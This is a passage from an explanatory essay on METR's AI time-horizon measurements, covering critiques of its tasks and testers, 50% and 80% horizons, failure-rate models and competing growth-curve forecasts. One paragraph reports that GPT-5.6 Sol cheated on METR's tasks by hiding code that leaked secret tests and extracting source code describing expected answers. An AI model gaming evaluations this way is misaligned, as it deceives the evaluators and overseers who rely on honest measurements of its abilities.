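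Another possible correction would instead raise the estimate. METR calculates task lengths only from successful attempts, which leaves out people who worked for hours and gave up. It excluded failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. ErnestScribbler found that including them raises horizons by 28 to 47%. If the same increase applied to the noise-corrected value for Opus 4.6, the horizon would be about 10 to 11 hours, not far below the published figure. A forecaster has no good reason to prefer any exact starting point between about 5 and 18 hours.

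### Objections to the tasks and the testers

Witkin thinks METR's data are unsuitable, a problem that better statistics can't fix. He points out that in the original study no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the longer tasks. Since METR itself regards messier tasks as closer to real work, he argues that this should have been the headline result.

METR accepts that its tasks are much tidier than most work, and says its follow-up research found that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored on overall quality than when a program checks the result. The January clarification explains why the problem is hard to fix. Developers can train a model on any task that a program can score, so to avoid overstating the models' abilities, METR would need tasks more realistic than the developers' own training material. Witkin's 30% is for models from early 2025 and before,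 whose horizons were about one hour at most, so it is weak evidence of how Opus 4.6 would do on messy work. But he is right that the "12 hours" figure describes performance on tidy tasks.

Even among tidy tasks, the horizon depends heavily on the field. According to the clarification, METR found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen, partly because the models interpret images poorly. People often defend METR's chart by citing its finding of exponential growth in other fields. Witkin replied in a comment at Transformer, which published his article, that those measurements share the chart's faults and that many of their human times are annotators' guesses. His reply weakens the case for a general trend, but not the finding that horizons differ enormously between fields. That finding is reason enough not to treat Opus 4.6's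 12 hours as a general level of ability.

Witkin's other main criticism concerns the people who supplied the human times. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional contacts. For the set that provided most of the longer tasks, 140 engineers made 563 attempts. The original study used 286 successful attempts on 97 tasks, about three per task. Witkin considers the group far too small and too narrowly recruited to represent software engineers in general. He also objects that METR paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work.

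METR paid people by the hour, but Witkin's own account shows that it added a bonus for success and another for finishing faster than everyone else. The speed bonus was the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task. If people averaged four hours on a task at $50 an hour, an engineer who took an extra hour earned another $50 but risked losing a $200 bonus. Hourly pay still gave someone with no hope of being fastest a reason to take longer.

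The narrow recruitment is a more serious problem. METR concedes that leading engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its testers, and that its conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis gives a rough idea of the possible size of the bias. If METR's testers as a group were too slow or too fast by as much as individual testers differ from each other, horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, which would put Opus 4.6 anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. Because all models would share this error, Witkin's objection weakens the 12-hour estimate more than the trend.

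Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers. He could identify 35 of the 46 families of longer tasks in the original suite. Eleven of those had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. METR's comparison of private and public tasks partly answers this concern, because most models do about equally well without the public ones. But METR classed only 28 of the 157 tasks in this set as public, a much smaller share than Witkin found among the families, so the comparison may have kept some tasks that he would have removed.

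Another critic counted only 14 tasks of between one and four hours in the original suite, the range in which the leading models improved during 2025. METR had published descriptions of the tasks, and many concerned cybersecurity or machine learning, which developers were working on anyway. A company could therefore raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, even without meaning to. Having so few tasks also produced odd results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks of one to two hours but at none of the six between two and four hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. The critic also suspected that the logistic curve would produce exponential growth almost regardless of the data.

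That last suspicion turned out to be wrong. A METR researcher replaced the logistic curve with a straight line and still found exponential growth. Another reader assumed no fixed shape and estimated the success rate at each task length from tasks of similar length. His interval for each model's horizon included every length at which the data were compatible with 50% success. These intervals were wider, because tasks of very different lengths no longer helped determine the horizon, but the trend was much the same. The critic then accepted that the choice of curve probably didn't matter. The concern about training on similar problems remains, because reanalyzing the same test results can't separate general improvement from practice on METR's kind of task.

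### When the suite runs out of hard tasks

By May 2026, METR could give only a lower bound for the best model's time horizon. It listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. The same page lists no time horizon for three other recent models, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR says it has limited capacity and publishes an estimate only when it is confident in it.

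Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that Mythos Preview exhausted the suite only at a success rate of 50%, and that plenty of room is left at 80%. That is a fair point about the tasks, because an 80% horizon falls at lengths where the suite has many more of them, so METR could keep measuring it for longer. But according to the March note, the 80% horizon is also the most sensitive to the choice of curve, and a single careless failure on an easy task can distort it. METR would probably have to change its method to make good use of the remaining room.

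The estimate can also depend heavily on how cheating is counted. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but several of the most informative long tasks then have no results, so the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, or almost six years of full-time work.

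None of these figures measures how well GPT-5.6 Sol would do if it worked honestly. The lowest would be right only if the model would have failed every task on which it cheated, and the highest only if it would have passed them all. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. That judgment may well be right, but because it is based partly on the trend, a forecaster can't use it as new evidence that the trend has continued.

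Longer tasks would restore the upper limit, but they are expensive. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many experienced programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part. A later section describes the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which turns to longer and less structured tasks.

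## Claude Opus 4.5: five hours at 50% success, under half an hour at 80%

When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, using the original task suite, it estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest it had recorded. The 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A forecaster tracking only the 80% horizon would therefore have seen almost no progress, despite the large gain in the 50% horizon.

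### One curve, two horizons

METR reads the 80% horizon off the same logistic curve as the 50% horizon. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so the quantity inside σ has to equal the natural logarithm of 4. Solving β(ln h − ln t) = ln 4 for t gives the formula in METR's March 2026 note:

80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β)

The ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope, β. With a β of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, was close to that. For Opus 4.5 the ratio is 27/289, or 0.093, which implies a β of about 0.58. (These values go with natural logarithms. The hypothetical model with a β of 0.7 in base-2 logarithms has a β of 1.01 on this scale.)

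The curve's slope is so gentle that doubling a task's length from 4 hours 49 minutes lowers predicted success only from 50% to 40%, but predicted success is still only 90% on seven-minute tasks. Readers on LessWrong worked out from METR's chart that Opus 4.5 solved about a quarter of the tasks of two to four hours and about half of those of 4 to 16 hours. The curve can only fall as tasks get longer, so it has to fall slowly to fit both results. A penalty on steep curves also helped to flatten it. METR removed that penalty, which had generally lowered 80% horizons, in March 2026, after publishing these figures.

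As with Claude Opus 4.6, the standard curve probably exaggerates the gap between the two horizons, and errors in the human times probably lower the 80% value further. If Opus 4.5's first figures shifted by the largest amounts METR found for recent models when it tried other curves, its horizons would be about 188 and 54 minutes, making the gap 3.5-fold instead of tenfold. The gap also narrowed when METR changed the tasks. On the enlarged suite, the 50% horizon was 320 minutes, and Thomas Kwa, who was lead author on METR's original paper, has said he believed the 80% horizon was 42 minutes.

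### A half-life for agents

A simple rule for how far apart the horizons should be comes from Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task's human time, however far it has got. Success then halves with each further stretch as long as the 50% horizon, T50, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life:

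p = 2^(−t/T50)

An agent with even odds of finishing Monday's work has one chance in four of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. Dividing the chain more finely doesn't change the chance of success, so a 60-minute task is as hard as six 10-minute tasks in a row. If agents do fail this way, they are bad at recovering from their earlier mistakes. Ord judged, without a formal comparison, that the half-life curve fits the results of Kwa and colleagues about as well as the logistic curve does, with one adjustable number instead of two.

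Under this model, T50 determines the horizon at any other success rate q, which is T50 × ln q / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is 0.32 of T50, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

The constant-failure-rate model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes for Opus 4.5, more than three times METR's figure. It also predicts 94% success on 27-minute tasks, where METR's curve gives 80%, so Opus 4.5 seems to fail short tasks about three times as often as its 50% horizon would suggest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 80% to 50% horizon was 0.25, close enough to the predicted 0.32 for noise to explain the difference. Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.093 is harder to explain by noise, although the problems with the fit probably account for part of the gap.

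METR's curves have another possible explanation besides a chain of subtasks. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a response to Ord, treats each task as an opponent with a chess-style rating, and the task's length as the exponential of that rating. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the agent succeeds with probability h/(h + t), which is METR's logistic curve with a β of exactly 1. That would give Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 72 minutes without assuming any failure rate per minute.

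People don't follow the half-life curve either. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant failure rate would give a success rate of 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, apparently because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles instead of every 1.5 hours.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also noted that pooling people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

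### Whether the failure rate falls during a task

The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last, relaxes the assumption of a constant failure rate:

p = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k sets how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant when k is 1, which gives Ord's curve. It falls over time when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1. The 80% horizon is T50 × 0.322^(1/k), so METR's first two figures for Opus 4.5 require a k of about 0.48. This value is calculated from those two points and is not a published fit. The table extends the three curves to other success rates in the same way. Its last row assumes that horizons double every seven months and keep the same ratios.

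| Opus 4.5, from METR's first figures | Half-life | Logistic (β about 0.58) | Weibull (k about 0.48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 93 min | 27 min | 27 min |
| 90% horizon | 44 min | 7 min | 6 min |
| 99% horizon | 4 min | 7 s | 2.5 s |
| Success on a task of 9 h 38 min | 25% | 40% | 38% |
| Time for the 99% horizon to reach today's 50% horizon | 3.6 years | 6.6 years | 7.5 years |

Nobody should take the values in seconds literally, since a few careless failures on easy tasks could produce them.

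Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The paper relies on Weibull fits by Gus Hamilton, who found a shape parameter k significantly below 1 for every model. Ord puts most of the values near 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

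Because Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was weak, Hamilton expected its k to be closer to the human value, and he was puzzled when the fit gave one similar to other agents'. METR's enlarged task suite may explain much of this. Hamilton had added Opus 4.5 from METR's newer data, where horizons of 320 minutes at 50% and 42 minutes at 80% imply a k of 0.56, close to the other models'.

In Hamilton's comparison, the logistic curve fits slightly better overall than the Weibull. METR found in its March note that the two predicted tasks left out of the fit about equally well. But Ord reports that the 99% horizon from Hamilton's Weibull curves is a twentieth of the logistic value. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he considers its mechanism more plausible, and he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

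That conclusion is sound, but the title of Ord's post is stronger than the fits can support. Ord had himself noted, in a footnote to his 2025 paper, that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can look like a falling failure rate. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have one of eight hours, with a constant failure rate within each task. Average success would fall from 36% on four-hour tasks to 25% on eight-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, it would fall from 36% to 13%. The agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at four hours, so almost all of the further decline comes from the easy ones.

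Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that any logistic horizon curve with a β of 1 or less could come either from tasks with constant failure rates or from tasks whose failure rates rise as the agent works. A curve meets this condition on β when its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.5.

Repeated runs of the same task provide better evidence. If the failure rate is constant, a model is as likely to succeed twice at one task as to succeed once at a similar task twice as long. If the rate falls, the longer task would have to be more than twice as long to be equally hard. Zhao made this comparison on METR's public data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For five leading models on the old suite, including Opus 4.5, the results suggested a rising rate.

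Zhao concedes that the rise may only mean tasks get harder for agents faster than human time suggests. On the enlarged suite, the result also disappears when Zhao keeps only the tasks that people have actually timed. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI tools did much of the mathematics and wrote the code. The paper gives forecasters good reason to drop the claim that agents become safer to leave alone once they have worked for an hour without failing, but not enough reason to believe the opposite.

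### A typical task or a random one

Because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, "80% success" can mean two things. An agent might succeed 80% of the time on a task of typical difficulty for its length, or on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks of that length. An agent that succeeds 97% of the time on an easy one-hour task, 80% on a typical one and 20% on a hard one meets the first definition, but averages only 66% over the three. The hard task lowers the average far more than the easy one can raise it. At 50%, easy and hard tasks shift the average equally in opposite directions if difficulty is spread evenly around the typical task, so the two definitions agree.

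The spread in METR's suite is large. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model ran the same task repeatedly, the runs all passed or all failed in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% if task length alone determined the chance of success.

A re-analysis posted on LessWrong in February 2026 used a statistical model from educational testing to estimate how this spread affects the 80% horizon. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for agents as an average task 4.7 times as long. The author estimated that the 80% horizon was roughly ten times longer on typical tasks than on randomly chosen ones, with a wider gap for some models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on typical tasks and 48 seconds on random ones, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes.

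The author argued that the random-task horizon is the one that matters in practice, and that METR reports something closer to the typical-task horizon. Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the random-task horizon, because METR fits its curve to every run on every task, including the unusually hard ones. For the model he took to be Opus 4.5, the re-analysis gave 110 minutes on typical tasks and 5 minutes on random ones, compared with METR's 42 minutes. The author withdrew the claim about METR's method but doubted that METR's figure matches either definition.

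Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the random-task horizon is the right one to report. But his own statistical model, which uses that definition, gave recent leading AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the re-analysis had counted errors in the human times as differences in difficulty, because it included tasks whose lengths are only estimates, while he had used tasks that people had timed. If his factor of two holds for Opus 4.5, its 80% horizon is 5 minutes according to the re-analysis and 84 minutes according to Barry's model. That difference is four doublings, or more than two years of progress at seven months per doubling.

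The random-task rate is the relevant one for a manager who can't tell which tasks the agent will find hard. A manager who has learned which kinds of task the agent handles well can do better, because results on any one task are fairly consistent. Zhao cites an October 2026 preprint that found that requiring four successes in four runs shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. The factor would be four if all tasks of the same length were equally hard and had a constant failure rate.

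### Work that needs 99%, and why nobody can measure it

METR's January clarification calls for a success rate of 98% or more for work where reliability is critical and the results are hard to check. If each success saves an hour and each unnoticed failure takes 50 hours to fix, the agent has to succeed about 98% of the time to break even. Much lower rates can be good enough where failures are obvious and quick to fix. OpenAI's researchers spend heavily on agents that complete an estimated 35% of their four- to eight-hour tasks unaided, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

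METR publishes no horizon above 80%, and Kwa and colleagues considered the original suite too small to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence. According to the clarification, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, whereas TH1.1 has 228 tasks in total. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row, so even a perfect score would only just rule out a failure rate above 1%. Running the same tasks more often adds little, because repeated runs usually give the same result. The tasks have to be varied enough to include the rare kind that the agent would fail in actual use.

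Measuring a 99% horizon also requires that far fewer than 1% of tasks be faulty. If 2% of tasks had broken scoring programs, even a flawless agent would score only 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon at zero. That standard is hard to meet, given that METR removed or altered 68 of its original 170 tasks for TH1.1. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time reliably.

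Without a measurement, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, with doubling times of 207 and 204 days according to Kwa and colleagues. If METR is right, the 99% horizon trails the 50% horizon by a fixed delay of unknown length. The three curves for Opus 4.5 imply a delay of 3.6 to 7.5 years if horizons double every seven months, and 2 to 4.3 years if they double every four. The trends may not be parallel outside METR's suite. Naam reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

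## Four growth curves that fit the same data and forecast different futures

Forecasting the next few months takes little more than the current slope of METR's trend, but forecasting several years ahead also depends on the shape of the curve. Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), the LessWrong re-analysis behind the previous section's estimates of 80% horizons, fits four growth curves to the TH1.1 results, the latest of which came from GPT-5.2 in December 2025. All four fit about equally well. One reaches a 50% horizon of 125 years at the end of 2029, another reaches it in mid-2032, and a third almost certainly never does.

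### AI models as exam candidates

Moss used item response theory, a family of statistical methods developed for exams. Suppose 200 students sit a maths exam with 50 questions. A student's percentage depends partly on which questions the examiner chose, so 60% on one paper may reflect much more ability than 60% on another. Item response theory estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, from the record of who got what right. The version that Moss started from gives the probability of a correct answer as:

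p = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the student's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The discrimination a sets how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A student one unit above it has a 73% chance if a is 1 and a 95% chance if a is 3.

The same formula works with AI agents as the students and tasks as the questions. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) used a simpler version, with one number per agent and one per task. In about 94% of pairs of one successful and one failed attempt, the fitted formula gave the successful attempt the higher probability of success. That is a strong result for such a simple formula, although it was tested on the same data used to fit it. The paper warns that "difficulty" in this sense includes anything that makes agents fail, such as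 an overly strict scoring program.

Abilities on this scale have no natural unit. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. METR's human times supply a unit, and Moss built them into the model with two more equations:

b = c + k log t + e

θ = f(d) + u

In the first, a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of its human time t and includes a random part e, because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. In the second, an AI model's ability is a trend f in its release date d plus the model's own deviation u. A model's 50% horizon is the human time at which the average task's difficulty equals the model's ability. Because difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, the horizon grows exponentially if ability rises in a straight line.

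Moss estimated everything at once instead of in METR's two steps, so that uncertainty about each model's ability carries over into the trend.

The random part of a task's difficulty is the spread behind the previous section's 80% horizons. One standard deviation has the same effect as making a task 4.7 times longer. A one-hour task that is one standard deviation harder than average is as hard for agents as an average task of 4 hours 42 minutes, and one that is one standard deviation easier is as hard as an average 13-minute task. At two standard deviations, the equivalent lengths are about 22 hours and under 3 minutes. On Moss's straight-line trend, the horizon takes nearly ten months to grow 4.7-fold, so someone who knew the trend exactly could still be wrong by most of a year about when an agent will complete a particular task. Some of this spread comes from error in the human times.

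### One past and four futures

The table gives Moss's average date for each curve, with the 95% interval in brackets.

| Shape of ability over time | Growth of the time horizon | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Exponential, with a constant doubling time | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | Superexponential: each doubling takes less time than the one before | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
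| Power law | Faster or slower than exponential, depending on the fitted power | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | An S-curve that levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss included 125 years because it is linked to the AI Futures Project's "automated coder", an AI that can take over the coding work of an AI company. Going from one month to 125 years takes about 10.5 doublings. These take almost four years on the straight line and 25 months on the quadratic, or one doubling every 2.4 months on average. For the same milestone at 80% success, switching between the two meanings of "80%" moves the date by 10 to 20 months, while switching from the straight line to the quadratic moves it by about three years or more.

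The month in the table is probably a calendar month of about 720 hours, not the 167 working hours that METR uses. Moss's straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Tracing it back from September 2028 to December 2025 gives a horizon of 3.5 hours if a month is 720 hours, but only 49 minutes if a month is 167 hours. GPT-5.2's horizon was about six hours, so the 167-hour reading is hard to believe. If the table's month is 720 hours, the line reaches a horizon of one working month around the end of 2027, about nine months earlier than the table shows and much closer to the September 2027 that METR's own trend since 2023 implies.

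### Why the scores are so close

Moss compared the curves with two scores. The leave-one-out score adds up the logarithm of the probability that the model gives each result when fitted without it. The four totals differed by at most about 6 points. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where zero is perfect and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. All four curves scored 0.067.

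A gap of 6 points is small for a dataset of this size. Korenblit, a data-science undergraduate who later extended the model, used the same kind of score to compare three descriptions of how human completion times vary around a task's typical length. The best description beat the other two by 67 and 122 points because a few people take far longer than everyone else, and only that description allowed for enough of them.

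However, the leave-one-out score is a weak test of the trend's shape. Such scores usually leave out one result at a time, so many other results from the same AI model remain. Those results are enough to estimate the model's ability, and the deviation u allows the estimate to fall on or off the trend. The trend's shape therefore hardly affects the prediction of the missing result. Close scores show that the four curves describe the existing models about equally well, but they are little evidence of which curve would have best predicted the next model.

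Epoch AI's backtest, described earlier, is a harder test because it uses earlier models to predict later ones. In that backtest, a single straight line did worse than an alternative on METR's horizons. This is better evidence against steady exponential growth than anything in Moss's scores. But several curves that speed up in different ways remain possible, and their forecasts for 2030 differ as much as those from Moss's curves.

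Moss's fitted power law bends upwards, so within that family of curves the data do not support growth slower than exponential. But the saturating curve fits about as well, so the data cannot rule out a ceiling just above the newest models. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from Moss's prior assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

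Moss acknowledges that all the intervals in the table are too narrow, because the model treats the human times as known. Moss also did not check how much the results depend on the starting assumptions that a Bayesian analysis requires.

### Whether older models can settle it

Thomas Kwa objected that the TH1.1 results cover too short a period. He expected most of the curves to fit poorly to METR's older data, which go back to 2019. He guessed that a straight line and a power law that bends slightly upwards would fit best over the whole range.

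Moss then combined the old and new results and fitted all four curves again. The gap between their scores shrank to about 3 points, with a Brier score of 0.064, so adding the older models did not help tell the curves apart. The trend also has a visible kink around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, that no single smooth curve follows well. Moss concluded that using only the newer results was acceptable and probably preferable.

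As an alternative, Korenblit fitted two straight lines joined at a break. The break fell in early 2024, and the second line was nearly eight times as steep as the first. METR's doubling times suggest a much smaller change, about a factor of two. The difference may arise because METR's estimates hardly rose between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which makes any line through that period almost flat. Korenblit saw "a lean, not a clear win" for the bent line, which got 64% of the weight in the blend of straight and bent lines that predicted best.

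Kwa's objection is right in principle, since a longer record normally makes it easier to tell curves apart, but the extra data help only if the same process produced the whole record. If progress has been speeding up gradually since 2019, data from the early models help estimate the acceleration. If developers found a new method in 2024, the early models reflect a process that has ended, and including them biases the forecast. The horizons alone don't show which of these happened.

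### When a tenfold gain is easier than it looks

All four curves assume that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption in October 2026. They used a spline, a curve made of smoothly joined pieces, that could bend anywhere but never fall. All 26 AI models in the data shared the same curve. Five times, they fitted it to about four-fifths of METR's 79 task families and predicted the results on the rest. Its point estimates beat those of the best standard method on all 12 measures of accuracy.

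The spline described earlier is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a tenfold gain there is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A flat stretch like this can make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose AI models improve at a constant rate and the horizon normally doubles every four months, but going from 2 to 30 minutes takes only as much extra ability as one normal doubling. The horizon would then cover that range in four months instead of nearly 16. A forecaster who fitted a curve to that period would mistakenly extend the faster growth into the future.

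METR's published acceleration is probably not an illusion of this kind. Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with the abilities from their own model, rescaled to the same units, and found them almost identical (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line assumption smooths over the flat stretch, so its chart effectively tracks ability, even for models in that range. The rise from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1 therefore reflects a larger gain in ability than the spline alone suggests, but the minutes are less reliable as literal task lengths. Most of the later growth, from 40 minutes to several hours, lies beyond the flat stretch, and the spline and METR's method give nearly the same horizons for the strongest models.

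The finding matters more for long-range forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect tasks longer than 30 hours, METR's current limit, to follow the same straight line. Another flat stretch between a week and a month would make horizons jump, and a steep one would make them stall, even if AI kept improving at the same rate. Moss's table extends the line from hours to 125 years but has no tasks to show whether to expect a flat stretch or a steep one.

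### Scales without equal steps

Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the claim that growth is exponential. Gregory Lewis goes further in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), arguing that no existing measure can show whether AI capability is growing exponentially. Showing this would require a scale on which each step stands for the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius stands for the same amount of warming. Getting six answers out of ten right instead of four doesn't make a student 50% better at maths. An earlier essay, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, criticised people for plotting benchmark scores over time and inferring speed-ups from the chart.

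Item response theory doesn't solve this problem, because the spacing of its ability scale depends on the formula the analyst chose. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, uses a logistic curve. According to Lewis, the index's developers found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the benchmark scores equally well. Changing the formula barely changes the models' ranking but does change the distances between them.

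Lewis argues that hours are a poor measure of capability, even though their fixed length seems to exempt time horizons from the objection. He lists horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to hours, this one upgrade would be a larger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. The same is true of any exponential, because the latest doubling always adds more than all the earlier ones combined.

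Lewis also finds that the logarithm of a model's horizon rises almost linearly with the percentage of METR's tasks it solves. Each extra six percentage points corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon. *How to game the METR plot* had already found that accuracy on the suite's main set of longer tasks was enough to reproduce the trend. The steady rise in scores becomes exponential when METR converts it into human time. Lewis suggests this is because the time a person needs may grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Studies of how long people take to answer test questions also suggest this.

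Whether the evidence supports the word "exponential" depends on what the word describes, and there is little support for it as a description of AI capability in general. One reader of Lewis's post pointed out that steady growth in the Epoch index and exponential growth in horizons are the same progress in different units. "Linear" is therefore no better supported than "exponential". Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's horizons before testing for acceleration, to put progress on what it calls an approximately linear scale. On that scale, steady doubling is constant progress, and only a shrinking doubling time counts as acceleration.

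It still makes sense to describe growth in task length as exponential. The claim that the 50% horizon on METR's tasks doubles every so many months is about hours, and new measurements can prove it wrong. Ratios of horizons can also have a definite meaning, since under the formula in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, doubling a model's horizon doubles its odds of success on every task. Lewis accepts that slower or faster testers would not change the doubling time, but adds that this no longer holds if different kinds of people time the new, longer tasks, which is a real danger whenever METR extends its suite.

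*The "Length" of "Horizons"* also argues that time is often a poor measure of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but that doesn't make the voyage three-fifths as hard. Defenders of the trend replied that it is an observed regularity and needs no theory behind it. That is a good answer for next year's horizon on similar software tasks, but a poor one for a 125-year horizon, where there are no observations and the forecast depends entirely on the assumption that time keeps tracking difficulty.

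Lewis's most damaging point for forecasters is that the 2024 speed-up may come from how the measures are built. METR's suite combines very short single-step questions with much longer tasks. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, models improving at a constant rate would appear to speed up when they reached them. The Epoch index may have a similar problem. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Many of these newer benchmarks test reasoning, and they appeared just as reasoning models arrived. The two measures would then share a distortion, and their agreement wouldn't confirm the speed-up. WeirdML, the only measure in Epoch AI's study without a speed-up, is a single benchmark that doesn't combine different sets of tasks in this way.

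This weakens the case for a real acceleration, because agreement between the measures was some of the best evidence for it. But Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, since the statistical model may already correct for sharper benchmarks. The effect of the join in METR's suite also seems too small to explain the whole change. When Kwa and colleagues left out the short questions and fitted only models from 2023 to 2025, the trend was about 20% faster than the six-year trend, whereas METR's trend since 2024 is more than twice as fast.

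### Where the past stops helping

Past results constrain the near future. Moss's three curves without a ceiling all allow a one-month horizon between March and October 2028, so a forecaster who picks the wrong one may still be roughly right about that milestone. For a 125-year horizon, their intervals together stretch from July 2028 to October 2033, and the saturating curve adds a chance that agents never reach it. Better statistics on the same models would not narrow that range much, because the curves differ mainly where there are no data.

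Results from new models could help distinguish between the curves fairly soon. If we interpolate between Moss's average dates, the quadratic's horizon would be more than ten times the straight line's by September 2028. A gap that large would be clear despite the wide measurement intervals for individual models, provided METR had tasks long enough to measure it. A ceiling would be harder to recognise, because a few disappointing releases could also reflect a temporary slowdown.

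Until then, forecasters have to weight the curves on grounds other than the plotted data, such as whether they expect AI to speed up its own development or run short of computing power. Two forecasters can therefore accept all of METR's measurements and still disagree by years about when agents will complete long tasks.

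## Forecasts that model the causes of progress: AI feedback and compute

Some forecasters model the causes of progress instead of extending METR's trend line. AI agents do a growing share of AI research, which could make each doubling of the time horizon take less time than the last. Progress also depends on computing power, or compute, and the horizon may grow more slowly if companies can't keep buying more of it at the same rate.

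The best-known forecasts based on AI doing AI research come from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In its month-by-month account, agents take over AI research, and superintelligence follows by the end of 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says the scenario's dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. By publication, they were earlier than the authors' median forecasts.

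### From a time horizon to a date

Until recently the group's main milestone was the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. To date this milestone, a forecaster needs the current time horizon, the horizon an automated coder would need, and how long each doubling in between will take. The forecaster then allows for AI speeding up AI research, which shortens the later doublings.

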